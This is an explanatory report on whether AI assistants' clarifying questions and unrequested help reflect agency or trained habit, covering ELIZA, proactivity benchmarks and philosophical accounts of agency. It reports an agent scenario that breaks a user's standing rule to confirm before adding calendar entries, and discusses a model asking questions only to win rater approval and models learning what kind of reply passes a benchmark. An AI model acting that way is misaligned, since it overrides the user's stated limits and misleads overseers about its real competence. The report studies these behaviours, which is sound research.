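# Does Proactive Information-Seeking by Learned Systems Show Agency or Learned Pattern-Following?

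## What does it mean for a learned system to seek information, and what is in dispute?

A system seeks information proactively when it tries to find something out without being told to. For example, a chat assistant might ask a user to clarify a vague request, or a coding program might open a file that its user never mentioned. This report is about learned systems, whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data or reward rather than from hand-written rules. People disagree about whether proactive information-seeking by these systems shows agency or learned pattern-following.

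If a user writes "Book us a table for Friday", a system could produce the reply "This Friday or next?" in three ways. It could follow a programmer's rule that looks for the word "book" and a weekday without a date, then prints the question with the weekday filled in. It could be a model that learned the question as a likely continuation of the request, because its training data held thousands of booking conversations in which a weekday without a date often led to a similar question. Or it may represent two candidate dates, calculate that booking the wrong evening would be worse than sending one extra message, and ask for that reason.

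The words on the screen are identical, so they don't show which system produced them, but a change in the circumstances might. If the user wrote two messages earlier that the dinner is on the 16th, the script will still print its question and the cost-weighing system will not. The trained model might or might not ask, depending on what it picked up from its training conversations. Weighing costs does not require learning, since a programmer could write the calculation by hand, but a model might also have acquired something like that calculation while learning to predict replies, so the descriptions can overlap.

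### Language models, training and AI agents

Most of the systems in the dispute are language models, neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to act as assistants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that neural networks learn from examples rather than hand-written instructions. When a network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between its nodes.

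For a language model, the mistake is a poor prediction. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability *p* to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts the model to lower a penalty, −ln *p*, for the token that came next. Suppose a training text continues the booking request with "This Friday or next?" The penalty is about 4.6 if the model gave "This" a probability of 0.01, and about 0.7 if it gave 0.5. Over many texts, these adjustments make questions likely in the places where people asked them.

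Further training turns the predictor into an assistant. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, combined with preference optimisation, which moves it towards responses that human or automated raters prefer. Developers may also reward a model for finishing tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests. All of this training scores the model's outputs, not the process that produces them, so a developer cannot tell why a model asks useful questions just from having rewarded it for asking them.

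An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. In a 2026 post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs human input. The software and instructions around the model, called a harness, control when the model runs, what input it receives and what it may do. "Agent" here describes how the software is arranged, which leaves open whether the system has agency, meaning that it acts for goals based on how it represents the world.

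The harness makes an agent's questions harder to interpret. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that the agent must never submit expenses without the user's confirmation. An agent under that rule will ask before it submits. A learned model words the question, but the question results from a line that somebody wrote, much as the booking script's question did.

### Kinds of question, and looking things up

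A clarifying question is about what the user's request means or leaves out. With a follow-up question, the asker accepts what the user said and requests more information, as in "Is it a special occasion?" To tell them apart, Shaikh and colleagues recommend an "O.K." test: if a question sounds awkward with "O.K." in front of it, it is probably a clarifying question. The test comes from Benotti and Blackburn's *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications* (2021), and they trace it to work by Gabsdil in 2003. When a sergeant reports an accident, the lieutenant can answer "O.K. Who is hurt?", so that question is a follow-up. When someone remarks that a class has only two people in it and the listener says "Two people?", adding "O.K." in front sounds wrong, so that question is probably a clarifying one.

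The booking question shows a weakness in the simple version. "O.K. This Friday or next?" sounds normal, even though the question asks for something the request left out. Benotti and Blackburn explain such cases by the ambiguity of "O.K.", which can mean that the listener is paying attention, has heard the words, has identified what they refer to, or has done what the speaker wanted. They therefore test with the strongest of these meanings. "O.K., I've booked it. This Friday or next?" is absurd, whereas "O.K., I've booked it. Is it a special occasion?" is fine. They define a turn as clarifying an utterance at a given level if evidence of understanding at that level cannot come before it.

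The distinction matters here because a clarifying question is at least presented as addressing a gap that hinders the task. A follow-up may only keep the conversation going, so it is weaker evidence that a system lacked anything. Sorting real dialogue this way takes care. Benotti and Blackburn cite corpus findings that people most often phrase clarification requests as statements ("You mean the 16th"), so counting question marks would miss many of them. Shaikh and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 do the sorting. Without worked examples in its instructions, it often confused the two kinds, scoring 0.40 on clarifying questions and 0.70 on follow-ups, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. With examples, the scores rose to 0.85 and 0.91.

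Asking a question is one kind of information-seeking action. Others include running a search, doing an experiment, or looking at a file, all of which are useful for what they reveal. The booking system could check the user's calendar instead of asking her, and find that she is abroad this Friday. Anthropic's post describes a mixed case. An agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the expense software flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap, so it asks whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. Anthropic observes that an agent can fill some gaps in its information through its own research, while others concern preferences or intentions that only the user can settle.

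### ELIZA

Computer programs asked fluent questions long before language models existed. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described his program that held typed conversations in the style of a psychotherapist. It scanned each sentence for keywords. Each keyword had templates for splitting the sentence into pieces, and each template had stock phrases for reassembling them. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program found "you" and "me", discarded the words before them, swapped the pronouns and printed "What makes you think I hate you". It copied "hate" unchanged, as it would have copied any other word in that position.

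ELIZA ranked some keywords above others. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains both "I" and "everybody", and a reply built on "I" would only have echoed the sentence. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because he thought people who use such words usually have someone specific in mind. The program could therefore reply "Who in particular are you thinking of", which sounds shrewd because of the insight Weizenbaum had built into the ranking.

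When a sentence contained no keyword, the program used one of four stock remarks in rotation. These included "I am not sure I understand you fully" and "Please go on", so the apparent admission of ignorance appeared because its turn had come. The program could also store a transformed copy of an earlier sentence containing "my" and use it later, when a new sentence had no keyword. In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum printed, the user ends with the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA outputs a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come, which she had mentioned near the start. A human therapist who asked this would seem to have made a connection.

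Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) added that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program over a long period and knew it was a machine, asked him to leave the room after she had typed a few sentences to it. These are anecdotes, without counts or controls, but his explanation of them is persuasive. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist is ignorant of boats. The patient supplies that assumption herself. ELIZA shows that a system can ask questions fluently without having learned anything or having any goals.

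Weizenbaum disliked that ELIZA worked by concealing its misunderstandings, and in 1967 he presented a version that exposed them. The user typed in formulas for the areas of circles and spheres, gave the radius of a ball, and asked for the ball's area. The program asked whether it could assume that a ball is a circle (no), then whether it could assume that a ball is a sphere (yes), and calculated the area. When the user had already stated that a globe is a sphere, it calculated the globe's area without asking. The program asked only when it lacked a fact it needed, although a person had written every rule. Weizenbaum was willing to say that such programs "understood what they were being told", because we feel understood when someone asks relevant questions and then solves our problem. Anyone who finds this too generous needs a stricter standard than whether a program asks for missing facts,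 and theories of agency differ on what that standard should be.

### The two readings

On the agency reading, a system that asks "This Friday or next?" registers that it lacks the date and asks in order to get it. Evidence for this would be that the system asks about the missing item, stops asking once it knows the answer, and acts differently depending on what the answer is. Anthropic's account of the expenses case fits this reading, since Claude "might notice" that it does not know the cap and would use what it learns in its plan. If a human assistant behaved this way, we would say she was trying to find something out, and it is not obvious why a machine should have to meet a different test.

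On the pattern-following reading, the system asks because the request resembles inputs that were paired with questions in training, whether or not it lacks or wants the answer. The evidence for this reading is the training history. According to the same post, Anthropic places Claude in constructed ambiguous situations and reinforces the choice to pause instead of assuming. A model trained this way could well ask whenever a situation looks ambiguous, even if nothing inside it represented a gap in its knowledge. People also readily supply motives that are not there, as ELIZA's users did.

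Much of the available evidence fits either account. According to Anthropic, users interrupt Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude checks in about twice as often. Complex tasks may contain more gaps in information, and Claude may register more of them, or these tasks may contain more of the features that accompanied rewarded pauses in training. Anthropic presents the figure as a sign of what its training achieved. But Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and a rate cannot show whether individual questions addressed real gaps.

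Knowing that the behaviour came from training does little to settle whether it shows agency, because a learned system that really kept track of what it was missing would also have acquired its behaviour through training. A question that suits the situation is also weak evidence of agency when training has favoured suitable questions. The main issue is whether the question depends on surface features of the request or on the system lacking information that it has a use for. Some systems may fall in between, representing the gap accurately but having no goal that filling it would serve.

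The difference matters in practice, first for predicting what a system will do. Suppose the restaurant starts charging a large nonrefundable deposit, but the wording of the user's request doesn't change. A system that asks because a wrong booking is costly should now ask more readily, if it knows about the deposit. A system that asks out of a habit tied to the wording of requests will ask as often as before, and the habit may fail altogether when someone phrases a request in a way that never appeared in the training data.

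Trust also depends on the answer, largely because users who see an agent ask when it is unsure will come to assume that it has the information it needs when it does not ask. That assumption is sound only if the agent's asking depends on whether information is missing. A wrong assumption matters more with agents than with chatbots because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, an agent's autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm. Having an agent ask about everything would not solve the problem, because the agent would lose most of its usefulness.

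A further question is whether to attribute mental states to the system. Saying "It wanted to know which Friday" attributes a desire to it, and arguably some grasp of its own ignorance. People were ready to say such things about ELIZA, and Weizenbaum could answer them by printing the script, where anyone could see that the program had no such states. Nobody can do the same for a language model, because its behaviour depends on learned connection strengths that researchers still understand poorly.

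## What separates proactive from reactive behaviour, and how is the difference measured?

Reactive behaviour responds to an explicit request or a present stimulus, while proactive behaviour addresses a need without an explicit request. A booking system that finds a table because its user asked for one is reacting. If it also warns her, unprompted, that the trains stop early that evening, it is acting proactively.

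In a 1995 survey of research on intelligent agents, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings called an agent reactive if it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time, and proactive if it takes the initiative in pursuing goals. They wanted an agent to have both properties. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea of goal-directed initiative with research on personal assistants. It defines proactivity as anticipatory behaviour "intended" to address a user's needs, opportunities or problems without an explicit request.

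The two definitions classify some cases differently. If an airline cancels a flight and an assistant starts looking for another, the assistant is clearly reactive under the 1995 definition, because it responded to a change in its environment, but proactive under the 2026 definition, because the traveller did not ask. The word "intended" is also a problem, because it is disputed whether a learned system intends anything. Researchers who test for proactivity mostly avoid this problem by checking whether the help was unrequested and useful.

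Clarifying questions fit these definitions badly. Oh and colleagues exclude the clarification of ambiguous requests because they treat it as a separate research area with its own tests. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) also doesn't count clarification-seeking as proactive. Under its rules, asking "This Friday or next?" would earn no credit, but unrequested advice based on something the user mentioned earlier could. The benchmarks below therefore measure unrequested help, and some also measure how systems look up the information needed to give it.

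### Triggers

Oh and colleagues describe any piece of proactive help by five design choices:

- whether it belongs to the user's current task or to a separate one
- how soon the user will need it
- what triggers the search for useful work
- whether the system does the work while the user is active or during an idle period
- how far the system goes on its own: preparing material, suggesting it for review, or acting without further confirmation

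The trigger matters most for the question of agency. It can be a user's request, as when a programmer asks an agent to fix one error and the agent also finds and repairs another in the same code. It can be an outside event, such as a calendar notice of a meeting in ten minutes, which leads the agent to fetch the notes from the previous meeting. It can also be the agent's own review, as when a user is busy coding and the agent looks over an unfinished paper, finds that it needs an evaluation by human participants, prepares the materials overnight and suggests them in the morning.

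The last kind of trigger sounds most like initiative, but something other than the model still has to start the review, because a language model does nothing until its harness passes it an input.

Suppose the harness contains a timer. At two every morning it passes the model the user's recent files, with the instruction "Look for unfinished work and prepare what is missing." One night the model's output identifies the gap in the paper. The model alone has reacted, because it followed an instruction, but the model and harness together have acted proactively, because nobody outside them asked for anything that night. If the user switched the timer on herself, though, she arguably made a standing request that the model and harness are carrying out.

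The same ambiguity arises with people. A night porter who finds a burst pipe on his rounds was told to do the rounds but not to look for the pipe, so he deserves credit only for finding it. Likewise, the timer determines when the system runs, but not how much of the action the instruction had already specified. "Send me the forecast at seven" specifies nearly everything, whereas "look for unfinished work" leaves the system to find out what is unfinished. Initiative in this sense comes in degrees, and anyone who attributes it to a system should say which components belong to the system and which instructions count as requests.

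*Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes anticipating needs that the user has not stated from acting on the user's schedules, routines and automation instructions. It finds that OpenClaw and Hermes, two always-on personal assistants, still largely do the latter. The paper's own system, ProAct, uses the idle time after an exchange to predict what the user will need next. It scores each prediction for relevance, missing knowledge, added value and timeliness, and researches the ones that score highly. No user schedules this work, but the developers wrote the procedure that tells the system to predict needs, so ProAct counts as proactive only if a developer's general instruction is not a request.

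Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates running without a request from anticipating a need. Their benchmark, ProActEval, has 200 simulated conversations in which some needs become predictable once the user has raised others. Someone who learns that her employer matches pension contributions, for example, will probably want to know how to enrol. One version of the system did research in idle periods without predicting needs. It used about 70,000 extra tokens per conversation and anticipated none of the predictable needs. The full version anticipated about 43% of them and needed 6.9 turns to cover everything essential, compared with 8.1 for a purely reactive version.

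The extra running time therefore helped little without the prediction step. However, the number of turns is a poor measure of anticipation. ProactiveAgent, an earlier method that Hu and colleagues also adapted, anticipated only 32 of 1,572 predictable needs but still covered everything essential in 7.1 turns.

The boundary between proactive and reactive behaviour is also unclear for agents that monitor continuously. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang et al., 2026) defines a proactive agent as one that watches the user's screen in real time and makes contact when it detects a need. The benchmark uses 28,528 events collected from more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students, and scores the timing of help separately from its content. To test timing, the harness repeatedly gives the model the recent screen history, and the model outputs 1 for "help now" or 0 for "do nothing". Help that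 counts as proactive in this design is therefore still a response to a prompt.

Tang and colleagues compared the timing of human and model interactions using burstiness, (σ − μ)/(σ + μ), where μ is the average gap between interactions and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Events at random moments score about 0, and tightly clustered events approach 1. Human interactions, which had many short gaps and a few long ones, scored 0.787. When a language model chose from the same candidate moments whether to interact, its choices scored 0.166, much closer to random timing. Burstiness does not measure how many of the model's interruptions a user would have welcomed.

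A system can also set its own timer. In one of Oh and colleagues' test scenarios, a simulated shopper asks on a Monday whether a monitor costs £150. A good agent answers, works out that he also needs a £10 cable, and schedules a stock check for the next morning. Software starts the model on Tuesday, but only because the model scheduled the check on Monday. This is a better case for crediting the system with initiative than a timer set by the user, even though developers supplied the scheduling tool. Whose goal the check serves is a separate question.

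### Help that the user did not request

Harfi and colleagues designed ProactBench so that the model under test receives only an ordinary conversation. One language model plans which details a simulated user will reveal and, before the tested model replies, writes down what a good reply must contain. Another model plays the user, and a judge model grades the replies afterwards. The benchmark has 198 dialogues with 624 scoring points in total, and Harfi and colleagues tested 16 models on it.

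In one example, a user who has finished preparing for an event signs off, mentioning a plan to load the hatchback after work the next day. A reply that wishes the user a good drive adds nothing and makes no use of the plan. A better reply, also unrequested, uses it to suggest packing the car in reverse order, so that the equipment needed first comes out first.

The scored points fall into three groups. Early in a conversation, the model has to infer a need from one detail, and the best model passed 72.9% of these points. In the middle, it has to combine several details into a new conclusion, and the best model passed 75.4%. After the user signals that the task is complete, the model has to use an earlier detail to offer something useful for what comes next. The best model here, GPT-5.5, passed only 37.2%, and 14 of the 16 models passed fewer than 20%. Harfi and colleagues classified 1,079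 post-completion failures from eight models. In 44% the model closed with generic pleasantries, and in 45% it repeated work it had already delivered.

Standard benchmarks predicted help after completion poorly. Harfi and colleagues compared the scores with those on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following, mathematics and coding. The average correlation was 0.80 for early inferences and 0.86 for combining details, but 0.51 for help after completion, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.71. Kimi-K2.6, which comes close to GPT-5.5 on several of the standard tests, passed 7.4% of the points after completion. The low scores may partly explain the weak correlation, since there is little variation to predict when nearly every model fails most of the time.

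Harfi and colleagues conclude that the shortfall is "a behavioural default, not a capability ceiling". They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the grading criteria for each item and had it write new replies. Human raters preferred these to the model's ordinary replies in 80% of 144 comparisons, excluding ties. This is good evidence that people like such help and that the model can write it. But the criteria specified what kind of need to look for, so the experiment does not show that the model could have noticed the need without them.

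The exact margins are also uncertain. GPT-5.4 wrote the criteria and graded the answers, and GPT-5.5, from the same company, led on help after completion by 25.5 percentage points. When Harfi and colleagues had other companies' models grade a subset of the dialogues, GPT-5.5 still ranked first, but its lead shrank to 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 with Kimi-K2.6.

### Finding a problem in a pile of documents

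While ProactBench puts the useful details into the conversation, *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) hides them among a simulated worker's files. Each of the 1,000 cases in its benchmark, PROBE, contains about 79 emails, calendar entries and other documents, with one serious problem to find among them. In one case, a finance manager needs some data for a Monday meeting, but the supplier has sent it in a format he cannot use, and the IT department has not answered his request for three days. The system must identify the relevant documents, describe the problem, choose the one action out of about 25 that would solve it, and fill in that action's details correctly.

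Pasternak and colleagues describe this as finding problems without prompting. Whether it is depends on what counts as a request. Nobody tells the system what the problem is, but its answer must include one, so it does not have to determine whether a problem exists. A person told "something in this filing cabinet is holding up my work, find it and deal with it" would need skill and judgement, but she would still be carrying out a request.

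GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, leading models in 2025, tied for the best score, 0.40 out of 1, on choosing and specifying the action. Newer models may well do better. Three human annotators averaged 0.67 on the same part of the task, but they read summaries of about 1,000 tokens that left out the irrelevant documents, while the models had to read more than 100,000 tokens. The scores are therefore not a fair comparison of people with models, but the annotators' results suggest that the problems are reasonably clear once someone has gathered the evidence.

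GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 both scored 0.42 for describing the problem, but GPT-4.1-mini was much worse at identifying the documents that revealed it (0.19 against 0.65 out of 1). A system can evidently describe a problem correctly without identifying the evidence for it. GPT-4.1-mini did less well at solving the problem, scoring 0.20.

Pasternak and colleagues also tested three agent set-ups that had to search the documents with tools rather than receiving them all at once. All three used GPT-5-mini, which performed about as well as GPT-5 when everything was in the input. With search tools, none scored above 0.02 for describing the problem or 0.11 for solving it. The researchers point out that these set-ups normally start with something definite to look for, which they lacked here. It is harder for a system to decide what to look up than to notice information already in its input, though these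 scores also reflect how well the particular set-ups worked.

### Timing, permission and trust

An assistant can anticipate the right need and still fail the user by helping at a bad moment or doing more than the user wanted. Oh and colleagues built Proactivity-Gym to test anticipation, timing and scope together. It has ten scenarios, each lasting seven to ten simulated days, and three simulated users per scenario who differ in how much they delegate. The researchers tested nine models in up to three harnesses each, for 23 combinations, and ran each combination 90 times.

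Each run receives a capability score from 0 to 100 for finding needs and doing useful work. To test timing, each scenario includes a moment when two tasks compete and only one can wait. The agent gets credit if it attends to the urgent task and explicitly postpones the other. A separate measure records how often the agent goes as far as the user wants, whether that means preparing, suggesting or acting.

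Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 65.1 for capability, but it got the timing right in only 51.7% of runs and went as far as the user wanted in 52.4% of tasks. Every other model averaged below 20% on timing. Across runs, capability correlated weakly with timing (0.31) and with respecting the user's limits (0.34).

These correlations probably make the abilities look more separate than they are. Each run contains a single timing decision, scored as right or wrong, and such a coarse measure limits how strong a correlation can be. Within each family of models, larger models did better on every measure. The timing rule is also strict, because an agent that sensibly left the second task alone without mentioning it would have failed. Systems chose the urgent task in 44% of cases but explicitly postponed the other in only 11%.

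The harness made a large difference to timing. Claude Opus 5 handled the competing tasks correctly in 41% of runs in the Claude Code harness and 62% in OpenClaw, while GPT 5.6 Sol did so in 10% of runs in Codex and 26% in OpenClaw. The timing score therefore measures the combination of model and harness, not the model alone.

The results on permission are harder to reconcile with sensitivity to the user's situation. When simulated users had authorised agents to act, the agents made no valid attempt to do so in 77% of cases. Oh and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to act independently. Some of these failures may have other causes, but when an agent asks for permission it already has, caution learned in training would explain the question better than a need for permission.

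Oh and colleagues studied how people respond to these failures by asking 30 students and professionals to judge 14 written scenarios. Participants accepted correct help only 26.7% of the time when it competed with work in progress, but they accepted help prepared during idle time 97.8% of the time, even though it needed correcting the next morning.

Participants also cared about permission when nothing went wrong. In one scenario, a user tells an agent always to get confirmation before adding study sessions to the calendar. The agent asks first one day, but two days later it adds a suitable session without asking. When an agent went from respecting the user's wishes to ignoring them, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale. When it went back to respecting them, trust rose by only 1.27. The participants were few, already familiar with language models, and reading about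 agents rather than using one, so the effects may differ in size in everyday use. Still, the study shows why measuring helpfulness alone would miss much of what users want from a proactive agent.

### Why the system anticipated

A high score on these benchmarks is evidence of useful anticipation. Combining several details into a new conclusion takes more than ELIZA's reuse of stored sentences. But the scores do not show why a system anticipated a need. The advice about the hatchback could come from a model that represents the user's next day, including the unloading, and works out what would make it easier, or from one that has learned to follow mentions of loading a car with packing tips.

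Harfi and colleagues reward replies that pick up a specific earlier detail once the task is done and add something useful about it. A model that learned to do this after every task might score nearly as well as one that did it only when the user lacked something. To detect this habit, researchers need cases where the right response is to add nothing. Oh and colleagues include some, in which the user no longer needs help or has already solved the problem, but their capability score combines these with all the other tasks.

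Surface features may matter. Harfi and colleagues gave their simulated users 24 communication styles, and several strong models gave much less help after task completion when the user's style was difficult. GPT-5.5 was less affected. If the underlying needs were the same, this would suggest the other models were responding partly to how the user talked. But the conversations also differed in other ways, and terse users revealed fewer details, so even a model that tracked needs accurately might have had less information about what they needed.

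Pasternak and colleagues found a similar effect in a small comparison. GPT-5 scored 0.95 at identifying the relevant documents in cases generated by GPT-5-mini, but 0.56 in cases generated by Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 may have picked up on familiar patterns in text from a related model, or Claude may have written harder cases.

Training on the benchmarks would make the scores even harder to interpret. Harfi and colleagues suggest pairing a model's ordinary replies with those it writes when given the grading criteria, and using the pairs for preference optimisation. This would probably give users more of the help they like, but the model could then score well either because it had become better at noticing needs or because it had learned what kind of reply passes.

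## What would make a question the act of an agent?

People usually ask questions because they want to know the answers. In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle made wanting the answer a condition of asking a question, and called it the sincerity condition. His other conditions are that the speaker does not know the answer, cannot count on the listener to volunteer it, and speaks in order to get it. Exam questions are an exception, because the teacher knows the answer and wants to find out whether the pupil does.

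A question can be asked without any desire for the answer. Searle held that an insincere promise is still a promise, and questions seem to work the same way. A cashier who says "How are you?" without caring has still asked. A booking system that outputs "This Friday or next?" may likewise have asked a question even if it wants nothing. Whether it could want to know the date depends on what agency requires, and philosophers disagree widely about that.

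### Beliefs, desires and predictions

Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) defines a reason for acting as a desire, or other favourable attitude, towards actions of a certain kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. For someone to act for that reason, the desire and belief must also cause the action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Davidson explains that he needed causation because people can have many reasons for what they do but act on only one. A receptionist who asks "This Friday or next?" may want both to get the date right and to seem attentive. She asks for the sake of the date only if her desire to get it right caused her to ask.

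For Davidson, the booking system's question is therefore an action if the system wants to book the right evening, believes that asking will reveal which evening that is, and asks because of this desire and belief. A model that had learned to seek high ratings, and asked because it believed that raters like questions, would also be acting for a reason, but it would have no interest in the date. It would meet Davidson's conditions but not Searle's. So evidence that a system acts for goals is not by itself evidence that it asks in order to find something out.

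Davidson's account is hard to apply to software because it starts from beliefs and desires, and it is unclear how to tell whether a program has any. Daniel Dennett proposed a way to decide in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Taking the intentional stance means predicting what something will do by assuming that it has certain beliefs and goals and acts rationally on them. If this works better than other ways of predicting its behavior, Dennett thought, the thing has those beliefs and goals, and no deeper fact is needed. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2024) applies the idea to machines. Supposing that a chess program wants to capture the queen helps us understand it better, but supposing that a pocket calculator wants correct answers adds nothing to our predictions.

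The booking script from the first section is like the calculator. Anyone who has read its rule knows when it will print the question, and if we assume it wants the date, we will wrongly expect it not to ask once the user has given one. If we assume the same of the system that weighs consequences, we will correctly predict that it will check a calendar if it can and ask more readily when a mistake would be more serious.

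More than one goal may fit a language model's behaviour. Dung suggests that we can best predict a sufficiently complex model trained only on text by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. Such a model would output "This Friday or next?" where a human writer probably would have. In ordinary bookings, attributing this goal gives the same predictions as attributing the goal of booking the right evening. The predictions differ when people tend not to ask but should. If a user wants a taxi for "midnight on Friday", many people would assume they knew which night she meant. A good text predictor would make the same assumption, while a system trying to get her home would ask.

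### Organisms and their own norms

Some philosophers think that this whole approach starts in the wrong place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, beings incapable of intentional action seem able to show genuine agency, and some accounts explain it without mental states that cause actions. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, take this route and begin with simple organisms. They require a system to do three things:

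- maintain itself as an individual distinct from its surroundings
- actively regulate its interaction with those surroundings
- do so according to norms of its own

A bacterium that swims towards food qualifies as an agent. It continually rebuilds itself, it powers and directs its swimming, and its need to stay alive sets the standard by which the swimming succeeds or fails. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease do not qualify as acts, because her body produces them but they serve no norm of hers. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's needs set the standard, but the cat does the warming, so it is not the kitten's act.

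By these conditions, asking "This Friday or next?" is not the act of an agent, because the standard that makes one evening right and the other wrong comes from the user and the developer. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the conditions to language models and conclude that the models fail, describing ChatGPT as "a library-that-talks".

A waiter also gets his norms from his employer. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this, as long as the individual internalises the norm and meeting or failing to meet it affects him in some way. A waiter who keeps confusing dates may be embarrassed or lose his job, whereas a wrong booking normally doesn't change a deployed model's connection strengths. Errors during training do change the network, but the developers chose the standard for what counts as an error.

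This account makes clear whether anything is at stake for the system itself, but it is less useful for telling systems apart. The crude script and the system that carefully weighs whether to ask both fail for the same reason, even though only the second would notice a date mentioned two messages earlier.

The answer may also depend on where one draws the system's boundary. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that agency can only be judged relative to a frame of reference, as can each of the properties Barandiaran and colleagues propose. In the previous section's example, whether the system starts anything itself depends on whether the night timer counts as part of it.

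Timaite and Castelle (2025) go further in *Agents without Agency*, drawing on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is a status people give to one another and to things, not a property that an individual has more or less of. They also suspect a motive behind talk of increasingly agentic AI, since it can shift blame from companies to their products. This concern is reasonable, because "the assistant decided not to ask" leaves out the developer whose choices affected how often it asks. But we cannot learn how a system will behave by studying what people treat as agents. ELIZA's users treated it as someone who wanted to know about their lives, but it would still have repeated its stock remarks in a set order.

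### Learning what asking leads to

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for a minimal kind of agency that machines could have. He compares two neural networks. AlexNet learned to label images. After each attempt, its training supplied the correct label, and its output did not affect which image came next. DQN learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). It received only changes in the score, never the correct move, and each move affected what it saw next. To play well, it had to learn moves that earned nothing immediately but led to positions where it could score.

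Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if it learned to produce outputs through a process sensitive to this instrumental value. DQN's learning rule shows what such sensitivity can look like. The network keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it adjusts the estimate in the direction of an error:

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

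Here *R* is the reward just received, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a booking system learns by this rule. Asking slightly irritates the user, which gives a reward of −0.1, but her answer lets the system make a correct booking, which gives a reward of 1. If γ is 0.9 and the system initially values asking at 0, the error is −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 − 0, or 0.8, and after enough repetitions its estimate for asking settles at 0.8. Guessing between two equally likely Fridays is worth only 0.5, so the system learns to ask, even though the immediate reward for asking is negative. If the user meant this Friday 95% of the time, guessing would be worth 0.95, and the system would learn to guess.

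A model trained only to predict text could learn to output the same question, but not for this reason. During training, its next input is whatever comes next in the text, regardless of what it predicted, so it never gets an answer by outputting a question. Butlin concluded in 2022 that such models are not agents.

Most assistants receive further training, and on Butlin's view the same question could be an action in one model and not in another, depending on how that training works. If a rater scores a single reply from the model, the score may reflect her guess that the answer to its question would be useful, but the model receives no answer. If the developers let the model ask, receive an answer and make the booking, and reward only the final result, training can reinforce asking because of what it leads to.

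Butlin says that a network trained on a record of everything a reinforcement-learning agent does would not itself be an agent, even if it imitated the original perfectly, because its learning was never sensitive to the effects of its outputs. This makes his account difficult to apply for anyone who can observe a model but has no access to its training records. The account is also of little use for predicting behavior, since the original and the copy would behave identically wherever the copying succeeded.

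The technical term "agent" can also lead readers to attribute agency to a system. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that researchers were already calling reinforcement learning policies "agents" by 1995, before deep learning, and not because they had found evidence of agentic cognition. The essay acknowledges that the success of reinforcement learning in video games and robotics is weak evidence of such cognition.

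The booking learner stores 0.8 as the value of asking but not the reasons for that value. If restaurants introduced large deposits, it would need new experience before the number changed. Dung calls this habitual control and contrasts it with goal-directed control, in which a system separately represents what its actions lead to and how good those outcomes are, then calculates which action is best. A goal-directed system that knew about the deposits could immediately start asking more readily. Psychologists test for the same difference in animals by making a reward less attractive and seeing whether the animal still works for it.

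Dung's account of agency has five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (the ability to affect the world directly), planning, and acting for reasons. A plain chatbot scores low on autonomy because it starts only when someone sends it a prompt, and low on efficacy because it only outputs text. Giving it a booking tool raises its efficacy but doesn't change how it came to ask questions. Acting for reasons is the most demanding dimension, since Dung thinks it may require a system to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. Butlin requires less in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), arguing that a system can reasonably be said to act for reasons if it uses a model of its environment to search ahead.

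*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition of agency that can be tested by experiment. It roughly defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it is not an agent because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

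Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse that can choose to go left or right on ice. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If an experimenter makes the cheese more likely to be on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, a mouse that is an agent will change direction. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, experiments of this kind reveal which variables are decisions and which outcomes those decisions are meant to achieve.

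For the booking system, the experimenter would change what asking achieves. For example, the user might be on a plane and unable to answer before the table is taken. A system that asks in order to learn the date should then stop asking and do something else.

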